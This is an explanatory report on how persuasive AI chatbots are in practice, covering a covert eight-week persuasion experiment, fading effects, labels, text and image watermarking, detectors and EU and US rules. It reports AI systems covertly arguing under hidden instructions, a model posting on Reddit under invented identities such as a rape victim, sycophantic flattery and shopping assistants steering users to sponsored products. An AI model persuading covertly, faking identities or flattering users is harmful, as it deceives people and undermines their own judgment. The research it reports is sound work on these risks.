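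Luck seems to play a limited part in whether an article spreads widely. OpenAI found that among AI-written posts from one batch, some got tens of thousands of views and others almost none, and that the popularity of the accounts that posted them was probably one of the main reasons. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, had earlier told Michigan Public (2024) that propagandists will struggle without a credible way to put their content in front of people. If success were a matter of luck, producing more articles could still help. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of any one article spreading widely, 100 articles would give a 10 per cent chance that at least one did, and 240 would give 21 per cent.

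Fraudsters can reach their targets directly by email or text message unless a filter blocks the message, and election campaigns can pay for advertising. The ease of generating text is therefore likely to matter more for fraud than for propaganda that has to attract readers on its own.

Claims on pages that almost nobody visits can still reach people if a chatbot repeats them, as happened with some of the Pravda network's articles.

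## From survey experiments to everyday use

Outside a survey, a persuasive chatbot has to reach people and hold their attention before it can change their views, and the change has to last until they vote or act. Suppose it reaches a share $r$ of the population, and a share $a$ of those people stay for a real conversation. If their opinions shift by $d$ points and a share $s$ of the shift survives, the average effect on the whole population is roughly

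$$E = r \times a \times d \times s$$

Researchers who run survey experiments mostly measure $d$. They pay participants, which brings $r$ and $a$ close to 1, and they ask for the final rating right after the chat, which does the same for $s$.

In ordinary life the other terms can be tiny. Tadepalli reports that when one campaign's chatbot texted voters in 2026, 1.7 per cent replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports a similar rate for an AI texting firm, whose 2.5 million texts led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1 per cent.

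Suppose a campaign texts a million voters, 1.7 per cent reply and 15 per cent of those stay. That leaves 2,550 people. If their opinions move by 10 points and 40 per cent of the shift remains on polling day, the average effect across the million is 0.017 × 0.15 × 10 × 0.4, or about a hundredth of a point. The real figure could be lower, because people who text a campaign back may already support it.

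### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions much closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and file uploads, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Only 4,423 people enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand, although the study paid participants.

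Participants used the service for four weeks before the experiment began. Those who already had a favourite chatbot could bring over a summary of their preferences from it. Software then assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions.
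- Another 1,106 used the chatbot without that instruction.
- The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

Under the hidden instruction, the chatbot could raise basic income at most once in a conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. If someone asked about automation at work, for example, it might mention basic income and add an argument for or against it. The researchers chose this subject to make persuasion easy, since few Americans have firm views on it and it connects with everyday questions about jobs and money. They paid participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, on any subject.

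| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.000 to 0.069 | 0.305 to 0.412 |
| Effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Gain for the chatbot's side on a $1,500-a-month proposal | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The tenfold gap between the two methods is far too large to be chance. It is less certain that the covert method had any effect. Its result is statistically significant only because Velez and colleagues had registered a one-sided test, which tests for movement only in the expected direction. Seven weekly surveys, which used a single question, found no clear effect. The gain was 1 percentage point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so it could easily be zero.

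### Why the covert argument did so little

Many people in the covert group never encountered the argument. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of them, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested topics about money on the home page. With these changes, the figure reached 60 per cent by the end of the eight weeks.

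Participants in this group held about 65 conversations each, and the chatbot mentioned basic income in 3.4 per cent of them. If every conversation had the same independent chance of including a mention, about 89 per cent of participants would have seen at least one. Presumably some participants often talked about work and money while others hardly ever did.

Missed exposure still explains only a small part of the gap. If the 40 per cent who never met the subject were unaffected, the effect on the rest was

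$$\frac{0.034}{0.60} \approx 0.057 \text{ standard deviations}$$

This closes about 7 per cent of the gap between 0.034 and 0.36. Velez and colleagues also used a stricter definition, which required the chatbot to argue its assigned side and not just mention the subject. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who had such a conversation by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068. That is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

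A bigger reason is probably that the mentions were so slight. The sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 words in the open chat, and they interrupted a conversation about something else. People who received more of them did not shift their views further. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings that person would offer. The third of people with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78, but the effect was no larger in the first group.

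Secrecy does not seem to have been the obstacle. In July, before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the same chatbot, which had hidden instructions either to argue that social media benefit mental health or to give a balanced account. The hidden slant moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the covert effect on basic income. The researchers had not registered this pilot in advance, and people may have less firm views on social media than on basic income. But the result suggests that a covert argument can work reasonably well when the person is already discussing the subject.

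Time may also explain some of the gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect minutes after it ended, whereas a covert mention might have been weeks old. The covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations had included an opening to mention basic income within 24 hours of the final survey, and 0.059 among those with an opening in the previous seven days. This pattern is consistent with an effect that fades quickly, but people chose when to discuss money, and those who had done so the day before may differ from the rest.

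Some features of the experiment probably made covert persuasion look stronger than it would be elsewhere. Opinions on basic income are weakly held, and the payments and the added news story gave the chatbot more chances to persuade than ordinary use would. Other features had the opposite effect. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions and did not train a model to persuade, as a determined company could. Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material.

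The comparison also depends on who takes part in surveys. In a pilot on Prolific, single conversations with the service's two models moved opinions on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations. The open conversation moved the recruited voters' opinions by only 0.36. Other differences between the two tests may explain this, but Prolific's members may also be easier to persuade than most people.

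### How long the effects last

Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks after the first, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. So nobody knows how much of the open conversation's effect lasted, though other follow-ups give some idea.

| Persuader and subject | Time since first measurement | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden slant on social media | 3 weeks | 58% |
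| GPT-4o on British policy, 2025 trials | 1 month | 36 to 42% |
| Hidden slant on social media | 5 to 8 weeks | 35 to 48% |
| Hidden slant on social media | 9 weeks | 16%, possibly zero |
| AI in the contest with experts | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| People in the contest with experts | 5 to 10 months | 5%, possibly zero |

The last two rows come from September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues asked everyone from their contest to rate the same policies again, and 2,782 people did. Among them, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, so the AI's lead shrank to 1.5 points. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, but the AI and the human persuaders lost similar shares of their audiences, so dropout is unlikely to explain the difference.

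Opinions seem to slip back quickly at first and more slowly later. In the 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 40 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the effect had kept shrinking at that rate, an initial 12.9 points would have fallen to about 0.001 after ten months. Instead, 1.9 points remained, which suggests that a conversation leaves a small, fairly stable change in some people. This is a rough comparison because the two studies used different models and issues.

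The effect that survives suggests that people in persuasion experiments don't answer only to please the researchers, since, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, such politeness should not last for months. Part of the immediate effect could still be politeness, and its disappearance would look exactly like forgetting.

How much the fading protects people depends on how soon they decide after hearing an argument. An argument heard in spring will have lost much of its effect by a November election, but one heard on the morning of the vote will have lost almost none.

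### How often people raise politics themselves

Users who bring up an election can give a chatbot an opening for political persuasion. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in September. About 5.75 per cent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51 per cent concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent asked whom or what to vote for. Velez and colleagues cite these numbers as evidence that such openings are rare. On their own service, only 0.74 per cent of conversations concerned the midterms.

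On Election Day, about 10 per cent of American Claude conversations touched on politics and more than 5 per cent were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). The share about elections or voting had grown about tenfold in six weeks. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* likewise found that users sought information more than recommendations.

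People asked Claude for help choosing how to vote far more often in contests that got little attention, such as judicial elections and ballot measures. Voters usually know little about these contests, and in the earlier experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure, a chatbot could move opinions by ten points or more. So people consult chatbots most about the votes on which they are probably easiest to sway, and any effect has no time to fade before they vote. However, Anthropic's figures cover only one company's users and count conversations rather than people.

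The share of people who discuss an election can be much higher than the share of conversations about one. If each conversation has a 0.51 per cent chance of being about an election, someone who holds 80 conversations over eight weeks has about a one in three chance of discussing one at least once. The true figure is probably lower, since people who follow politics closely are likely to account for many of these conversations.

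### The case for calm

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) that persuading people is easier than getting their attention, and that shifting a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs between $48 and $75 once the cost of reaching people is included, compared with $100 by traditional methods. At those costs, a campaign could persuade between 1.3 and 2.1 times as many voters on the same budget.

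That would be a useful gain for a campaign, but far smaller than the fall in the cost of writing a message, which suggests reaching people now accounts for most of the expense. The estimate is a calculation, not the result of a real campaign. The reply rates to campaign texts support Simon's argument. The basic income experiment partly supports it too, because even paid users of a chatbot often avoided the subject being studied. But attention limits an outsider far more than it limits a company with its own popular chatbot, whose users bring it questions every day.

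Tadepalli goes further and argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion working in the real world. Republican groups paid for most of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms, so he reasons that Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted if the ads had changed many minds. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is evidence against a very large effect, but little evidence against a small one. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and a four-point error could hide a one-point advertising effect in either direction. The advertisements were also mostly videos, while the experiments that worry people involved conversations. On influence operations, Tadepalli relies on OpenAI's first report, from 2024, but the Russian and Iranian operations of October 2026 spread further than any in that report.

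Linch also doubts that AI outperforms professional persuaders in the real world, but describes a case that is some evidence against this view. Researchers in Zurich secretly posted comments by GPT-4o on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. The model's accounts changed people's minds more often than about 98 per cent of ordinary users did. It invented identities to do so, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

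Nobody had paid these readers, and they did not know a model was writing, so the case is closer to real persuasion than any survey. It was also a serious deception of people who had not agreed to take part. But visitors to ChangeMyView come to have their views challenged, so the model did not have to win their attention. The result is good evidence that AI can persuade a willing audience outside a survey, but little can be inferred from it about people who are thinking about something else.

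### Repeated contact, memory and close elections

Most experiments last minutes, but people use chatbots for years, which raises the concern that small effects might build up. Weekly surveys in the eight-week experiment showed no such buildup. However, the chatbot mentioned basic income to each person in the covert group only about twice on average, so the experiment barely tested repeated exposure. Hackenburg and colleagues consider it an open question whether several long conversations would sustain or increase an effect, and no experiment has yet answered it.

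A chatbot that remembers its user might also be more persuasive. It could know what the person fears and which arguments worked before, and the person might come to trust it. The evidence so far gives this idea little support. Personal information hardly increased persuasion in the 2025 trials. In the eight-week experiment, the covert effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who had trusted the service beforehand and 0.021 among the others, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. Neither study tests the idea well, because a short questionnaire or four weeks of use is a poor substitute for a year of private conversations.

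The most straightforward worry is close elections, where Velez and colleagues say an effect as small as theirs could matter. Suppose 40 per cent of voters use a chatbot that favours one candidate, and it changes the votes of 1 per cent of those users. Then 0.4 per cent of voters switch. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by 0.8 percentage points, enough to reverse some results.

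The 1 per cent in this example matches the experiment's estimate for basic income, though the true effect could be zero. The effect on a well-known candidate would probably be smaller, since even open argument moved ratings of Harris and Trump only slightly in 2024. A judicial election is a more plausible target because few voters know the candidates and the margin may be just as narrow.

### When the owner changes the chatbot

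In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. Velez and colleagues mention conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The episode showed that a chatbot can suddenly start pushing a political claim on a great many users at once. It did not show that users believed the claim, and they could tell something was wrong when the answer had nothing to do with their question.

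An owner who wanted to avoid being caught would have to be subtler, and the eight-week experiment tested roughly that approach. It found a small effect, but people in the covert group were also slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot seemed biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and was trying to persuade them (by 0.13). They were a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Even so, they trusted it about as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages, though the weekly payment gave them a reason to stay whatever they thought of it.

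Arguing harder would probably put off more users. The researchers took 437 messages to which the chatbot had replied with a covert mention, and had a model write a new reply to each, with instructions to persuade openly. A reward model trained to predict what users like scored the covert reply higher in 67 per cent of the pairs, and in 80 per cent of those where the new reply mentioned basic income. These scores don't measure whether users would leave, but they suggest that a chatbot's owner can't easily make the covert effect as large as that of an open conversation.

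An owner could avoid much of this trade-off by having the chatbot slant its answers only when users ask about the subject. The social-media pilot comes closest to testing this, and its effect was five times that of the covert mentions. Such a slant would reach few people in an ordinary week, but many more just before an election, when they ask about candidates and ballot measures. No field experiment has yet measured how it would affect their votes.

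## Refusals, labels, detection and rules

A company that could slant its chatbot can also restrain it by training the model to refuse some requests, adding instructions to every conversation, screening messages with separate software and closing the accounts of people who break its rules. Other safeguards, such as labels and watermarks, show people where the text came from without restricting it.

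### Refusals and accuracy instructions

The conspiracy experiments provide the best evidence that restraint can work. GPT-5.2 mostly declined to promote the theories, and an instruction to be accurate cut GPT-4o's success at promoting them by about two-thirds. Costello and colleagues present that instruction as a proof of concept and don't expect it to stop a determined abuser. The instruction is a few lines in the prompt, and whoever writes the prompt can leave them out.

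A refusal learned in post-training is harder to remove, but further training can undo it. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone with suitable computers can retrain the model, and the developer will probably never know. A refusal by one company's model doesn't stop a campaign that can use other models. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement, who apparently went ahead without it.

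Refusals are also difficult to limit to dishonest requests. A debating student, a charity and a troll farm may all ask for the strongest case for a higher minimum wage, and their requests look the same. A model that refused them all would be useless for a lot of ordinary work. If it refused to argue for only certain positions, the developer would be choosing sides, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could skew public contests by deciding what their models will and won't argue for.

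A rule about accuracy avoids most of that problem because it applies equally to every position. Someone still has to judge which claims are accurate, and a model can mislead with true statements. Participants in the contest with expert persuaders could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend mostly on the people who build and run the models.

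### Labels on arguments

Governments like labels because labelling doesn't ban any content. Labels might also weaken persuasion, since people often rate news and health messages lower when they believe a machine wrote them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a GPT-4o message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

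The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the result by 0.11 points (interval −1.73 to 1.96), so an effect of a point or so remains possible. Almost 95 per cent of those who saw the AI label believed it, and only 31 per cent of those who saw no label had guessed that AI was the author. Many people therefore learned something new from the label, but it made little difference to their support.

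This makes sense if people were judging the content, since a fact about drug prices is equally useful whether a person or an AI wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that a label might do more against personal, human-sounding appeals. For example, the comments that GPT-4o posted on ChangeMyView as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor would be much less persuasive if readers knew that no such person existed.

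The label adds even less in a conversation with a chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, asked 1,500 British adults to discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it. They ran the experiment in the last week of July 2026, just before the EU's disclosure rules took effect. One group saw no disclosure. A second saw the EU's "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it. A third saw the same label plus the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

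Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the first group, 13.1 in the second and 6.3 in the third. The researchers could rule out an effect of the plain label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. At least 98 per cent of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI, and 29.5 per cent of those who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one.

Disclosing the instructions in a short notice halved the effect. Some of the reduction may come from the order to conceal, which sounds sinister, and a real campaign would presumably write something milder. People who have just read that a chatbot will try to persuade them may also under-report how far their views moved, to avoid looking gullible. But a notice might reduce persuasion more outside the study, because participants had to stay for at least two rounds, whereas someone at home could read it and leave. The notice also made people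 view the campaign's methods as less acceptable and support stronger penalties against it, so few campaigns will volunteer one.

Weaker notices have had less effect. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), AI shopping assistants steered people towards sponsored products in two experiments with 2,012 participants. When the researchers later explained the manipulation in full, sales fell by 5.0 percentage points among people who had seen an explicit notice during the chat, and by almost exactly as much among those who had seen none, so people had apparently learned little from the notice. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) similarly reports, from a study of 2,610 people, that warnings that an AI tended to flatter its users slightly reduced people's trust in it, by up to 0.18 standard deviations, but had limited effect on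 how far its advice swayed them.

### Labels on pictures

A label should matter more on a picture, because a fake photograph is no longer evidence once viewers know AI made it. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images, some labelled. Labels lowered belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other.

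How much a label lowered belief depended on its wording. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, a label saying that the image was made by AI and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. Labels that mentioned only AI hardly changed how likely people said they were to share or like a post, perhaps because people also share pictures they merely find funny.

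Every image was misleading, so the experiments didn't test whether labels also make people doubt honest pictures. Lin and Zhang's experiment on science texts, with 433 participants, gives some reason for concern, because an AI label made correct information less credible. According to The Debrief, the label also often made false information more credible. Readers may judge whether something is true by a label about how it was made, although such a label is a poor guide to truth.

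### Watermarks in text

A visible label depends on someone attaching it and leaving it there. A *watermark* is a hidden pattern in the choice of words, which the software adds as the model writes. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published the best-known method in 2023:

1. Before each new token, the software combines the preceding token with a secret key. It uses the result to divide the vocabulary into favoured tokens and the rest, with a different division at almost every step.
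2. It raises the probabilities of the favoured tokens a little, then draws the next token as usual.
3. Later, a detector with the same key reconstructs each division and counts how many tokens in the text were favoured.

A person who doesn't know the key will still use favoured tokens by accident. If they make up a share $g$ of the vocabulary at each step, an unmarked text of $T$ tokens should contain about $gT$ of them. When the detector finds $G$, it calculates

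$$z = \frac{G - gT}{\sqrt{T\,g\,(1-g)}}$$

The denominator is the standard deviation expected by chance. With $T = 200$, $g = 0.5$ and $G = 130$, the text has 30 more favoured tokens than expected, and the standard deviation is about 7.1, so $z$ is about 4.2. Roughly one unmarked text in 90,000 would score that high. The calculation treats tokens as independent, so a detector has to avoid counting the same coincidence many times when a phrase is repeated.

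The watermark is much harder to detect in short texts. If 65 per cent of the tokens in a 50-token message are favoured, the same share as before, $z$ is only 2.1, and about one unmarked message in 60 would score at least that high by chance. The signal is also weak where the model has little choice of words. After "The capital of France is", the software can't favour another word without making the sentence false. Editing weakens the pattern too, because a person chooses replacement words without using the key.

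Watermarking text by raising some tokens' probabilities can make the writing slightly worse. Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark reduces this problem for text by having the model draw several candidate tokens, which then compete in a knockout tournament scored using a secret key. Averaged over many keys, each token keeps its original probability. Google DeepMind tested this on nearly 20 million Gemini answers and reported in *Nature* in 2024 that users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic has explained how it will mark Claude's text, and that experts reject claims that watermarking degrades AI writing.

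If a detector finds a watermark in a long text, that is good evidence that a model wrote it, but not that the text is false. The absence of a watermark is only weak evidence about the source, because the text could come from a person, an unmarked model or a marked model whose text someone has since edited.

### SynthID and signed records for images

Images offer more room for a watermark because software can change many of a picture's colour values by amounts too small to notice. SynthID spreads its pattern across the picture, so a detector can often find it after ordinary changes such as cropping or compression, though heavy alteration can still weaken it.

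The main alternative is a signed record that accompanies the file. Many companies use C2PA, a standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The record lists the device or program that made the picture, and usually later edits. It contains a *hash*, a short number calculated from the file's contents. The maker signs the record with a private cryptographic key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone has changed the picture without updating the record, the hash no longer matches.

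A valid signature ties the record to the holder of the key, but a camera can take a genuine, signed photograph of a staged scene. The record can also be lost when a website discards the extra data in uploaded files. Its great advantage is that honest photographers can use a camera's signed record to answer anyone who dismisses real evidence as AI-generated.

Google uses both methods. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI among the company's partners. Wide adoption matters because a check for one company's watermark will miss other companies' watermarks.

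### Detection software and false accusations

Detection software works without cooperation from the company that made the model. It learns statistical differences between human and generated writing, then scores new texts. Early detectors were inaccurate. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that caught 26 per cent of AI-written texts in the company's test and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human ones. OpenAI withdrew it within six months. That year, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 per cent of English essays by non-native speakers, whose plainer vocabulary resembled generated text.

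The best commercial detectors have since improved a lot. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested three of them and an open one on human and AI-written passages. The strongest, Pangram, made almost no errors on medium and long passages. It could catch most AI text while wrongly flagging no more than half a per cent of human text, which the others could not do. Short texts remained harder. Results from one year may not hold for the next year's models. A text that a person drafted and a chatbot polished is also hard to classify as simply human or AI-written.

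Even a good detector can produce many false accusations when most of the texts come from people. If $\pi$ is the share of texts written by AI, $s$ the share of those that the detector catches and $f$ the share of human texts that it wrongly flags, then the proportion of accusations that are false is

$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,f}{(1-\pi)\,f + \pi\,s}$$

Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which AI wrote 500. A detector that catches 95 per cent of those finds 475. If it also flags 1 per cent of the 9,500 human essays, 95 of the 570 students flagged, or one in six, are innocent. If AI wrote only 100 of the essays, the detector would flag 95 of those and 99 human essays, so more than half of the students flagged would be innocent. In the first example, OpenAI's 2023 detector would have flagged 130 of the AI essays and 855 of the human ones.

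A platform checking millions of posts would face the same problem on a larger scale, with shorter texts. A detector's score is therefore a reasonable way to estimate how much AI text a large collection contains or to choose posts to investigate, but by itself it is weak grounds for punishing anyone.

### What companies count as a severe risk

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The first version, from December 2023, included persuasion as a tracked risk, but OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025. Under the revised framework, a tracked risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with earlier technology, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its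 rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

Critics objected at once. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told *Fortune* that the change looked like a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology and free expression, argued that the change ignored the danger to children, people who know little about AI and people living under authoritarian governments.

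OpenAI has a point about severity, because the measured effects of persuasion fade and no experiment has shown harm close to what its framework describes. Its bans have stopped some influence operations from using its models, but investigators act only after a model is in use. A test before release could give the public and other companies early warning that a new model is much more persuasive than the last.

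Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in ways that could reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale. The company judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it.

The threshold is hard to test directly, so Akbulut and colleagues used small stakes as an indicator, and argue that minor harms to individuals could add up to a large one for society. That is reasonable, but risking a £1 bonus is far from harm on a severe scale, and Google DeepMind has to judge how much one indicates about the other. Under its threshold, the company must still investigate and publish something about what it finds.

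European policy has reduced the difference between the two companies. In 2025 both signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, which lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that makers of the most advanced models should assess.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI since 2 February 2025. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, lists four conditions that must all hold:

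- someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system;
- the system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- the aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially;
- this causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Much of the persuasion in the experiments would fall outside this ban. A chatbot that persuades voters with accurate facts uses no forbidden technique. A sales chatbot that invents a deadline to sell a €20 product uses one, but the harm is probably too small for the ban to apply. GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 might have caused serious harm, but it was an unintended result of training, so a court would have to decide whether it was "purposefully" manipulative. A chatbot that cheats someone out of their savings meets all four conditions, but this was already illegal as fraud.

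An amendment in July 2026 extended the bans to AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The extension took effect on 2 December. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

### Transparency duties in Europe

Article 50 of the same Act covers much more ordinary uses of AI. The July amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave companies with existing products four extra months to mark their output.

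| Date | Duty |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Chatbots must disclose that they are AI |
| 2 August 2026 | Users of AI must label deepfakes and some published text |
| 2 August 2026 | New generative systems must mark their output for software to detect |
| 2 December 2026 | Systems on the market before August must do the same |
| 2 February 2027 | Companies' watermark detectors must work together |

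The law firm Paul Weiss' guide *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* explains how the European Commission reads these duties. A notice buried in the terms and conditions isn't enough. A chatbot may omit the notice if it is obviously an AI, but the Commission interprets this exception narrowly. AI agents must also disclose on whose behalf they act, which is closer to the kind of information that helped in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

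The duty to label text applies when someone publishes it to inform the public about matters such as politics or health. Text is exempt if a competent person has reviewed it and takes editorial responsibility for it. The duty also does not cover a chatbot's reply that only one user sees. In private conversations, where AI has been most persuasive, the main protection is therefore the notice that the chatbot is an AI, which is similar to the label that made no measurable difference.

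Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's law on political advertising, which requires advertisers to name their sponsors and explain how they use personal data to choose their audience. A similar rule for chatbots would require campaigns to tell people what they had instructed the model to do. This would work only if campaigns told the truth, so the researchers want these disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

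Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice for the technical details. The Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026 (European Commission, 2026), and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among them. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and show that their own methods are adequate. Companies that break the marking rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

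Under the code, most output should carry at least two kinds of machine-readable mark, such as a signed record and a watermark, because the Commission found no single method good enough. Plain text can't carry a signed record, so it needs only one mark, and text under 200 tokens (about 150 words) needs no watermark. Watermarks are hard to detect statistically in such short text, but the exemption covers most social media comments and campaign text messages.

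Companies must also offer a way to check content, normally free of charge. But the law firm PLMJ notes that the code reserves less reliable checks, including watermark detection in free-form text, for specialists. Someone who receives a suspicious letter may therefore have to ask a journalist or fact-checker to test it. Detecting AI content that has lost its marks remains optional because the available tools don't yet meet the Act's standards.

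### State laws in America

The United States has no general federal equivalent, so the rules vary by state. Since 2019, California has forbidden people to hide the fact that a bot is artificial in order to deceive someone into a purchase or a vote. Its AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires large providers to put hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and audio, and to offer a free detection tool, but it doesn't cover text. A later amendment moved the Act's start date to 2 August 2026, the same day as the European duties.

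Since 2024 Utah has required businesses that use AI to deal with customers to say so if a customer asks. New York and California require companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires a reminder at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, while California requires this for users known to be minors.

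Texas comes closest to a ban on manipulation. Since January 2026 it has prohibited developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. Because the law requires proof of intent, it probably doesn't cover a chatbot that encourages such acts by accident.

More than half the states also regulate deepfakes in elections, usually by requiring a disclosure or restricting them shortly before the vote. The US Constitution strongly protects political speech, including satire and much false speech, which limits these laws. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, ruling that one violated the right to free speech and the other conflicted with a federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.
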